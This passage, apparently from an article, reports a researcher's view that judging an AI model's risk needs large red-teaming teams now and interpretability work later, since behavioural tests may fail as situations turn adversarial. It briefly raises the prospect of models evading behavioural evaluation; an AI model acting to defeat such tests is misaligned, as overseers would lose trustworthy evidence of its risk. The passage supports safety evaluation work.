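The choice also depends on how soon results are needed. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to stop working as AI takes on more important tasks and situations become more adversarial.
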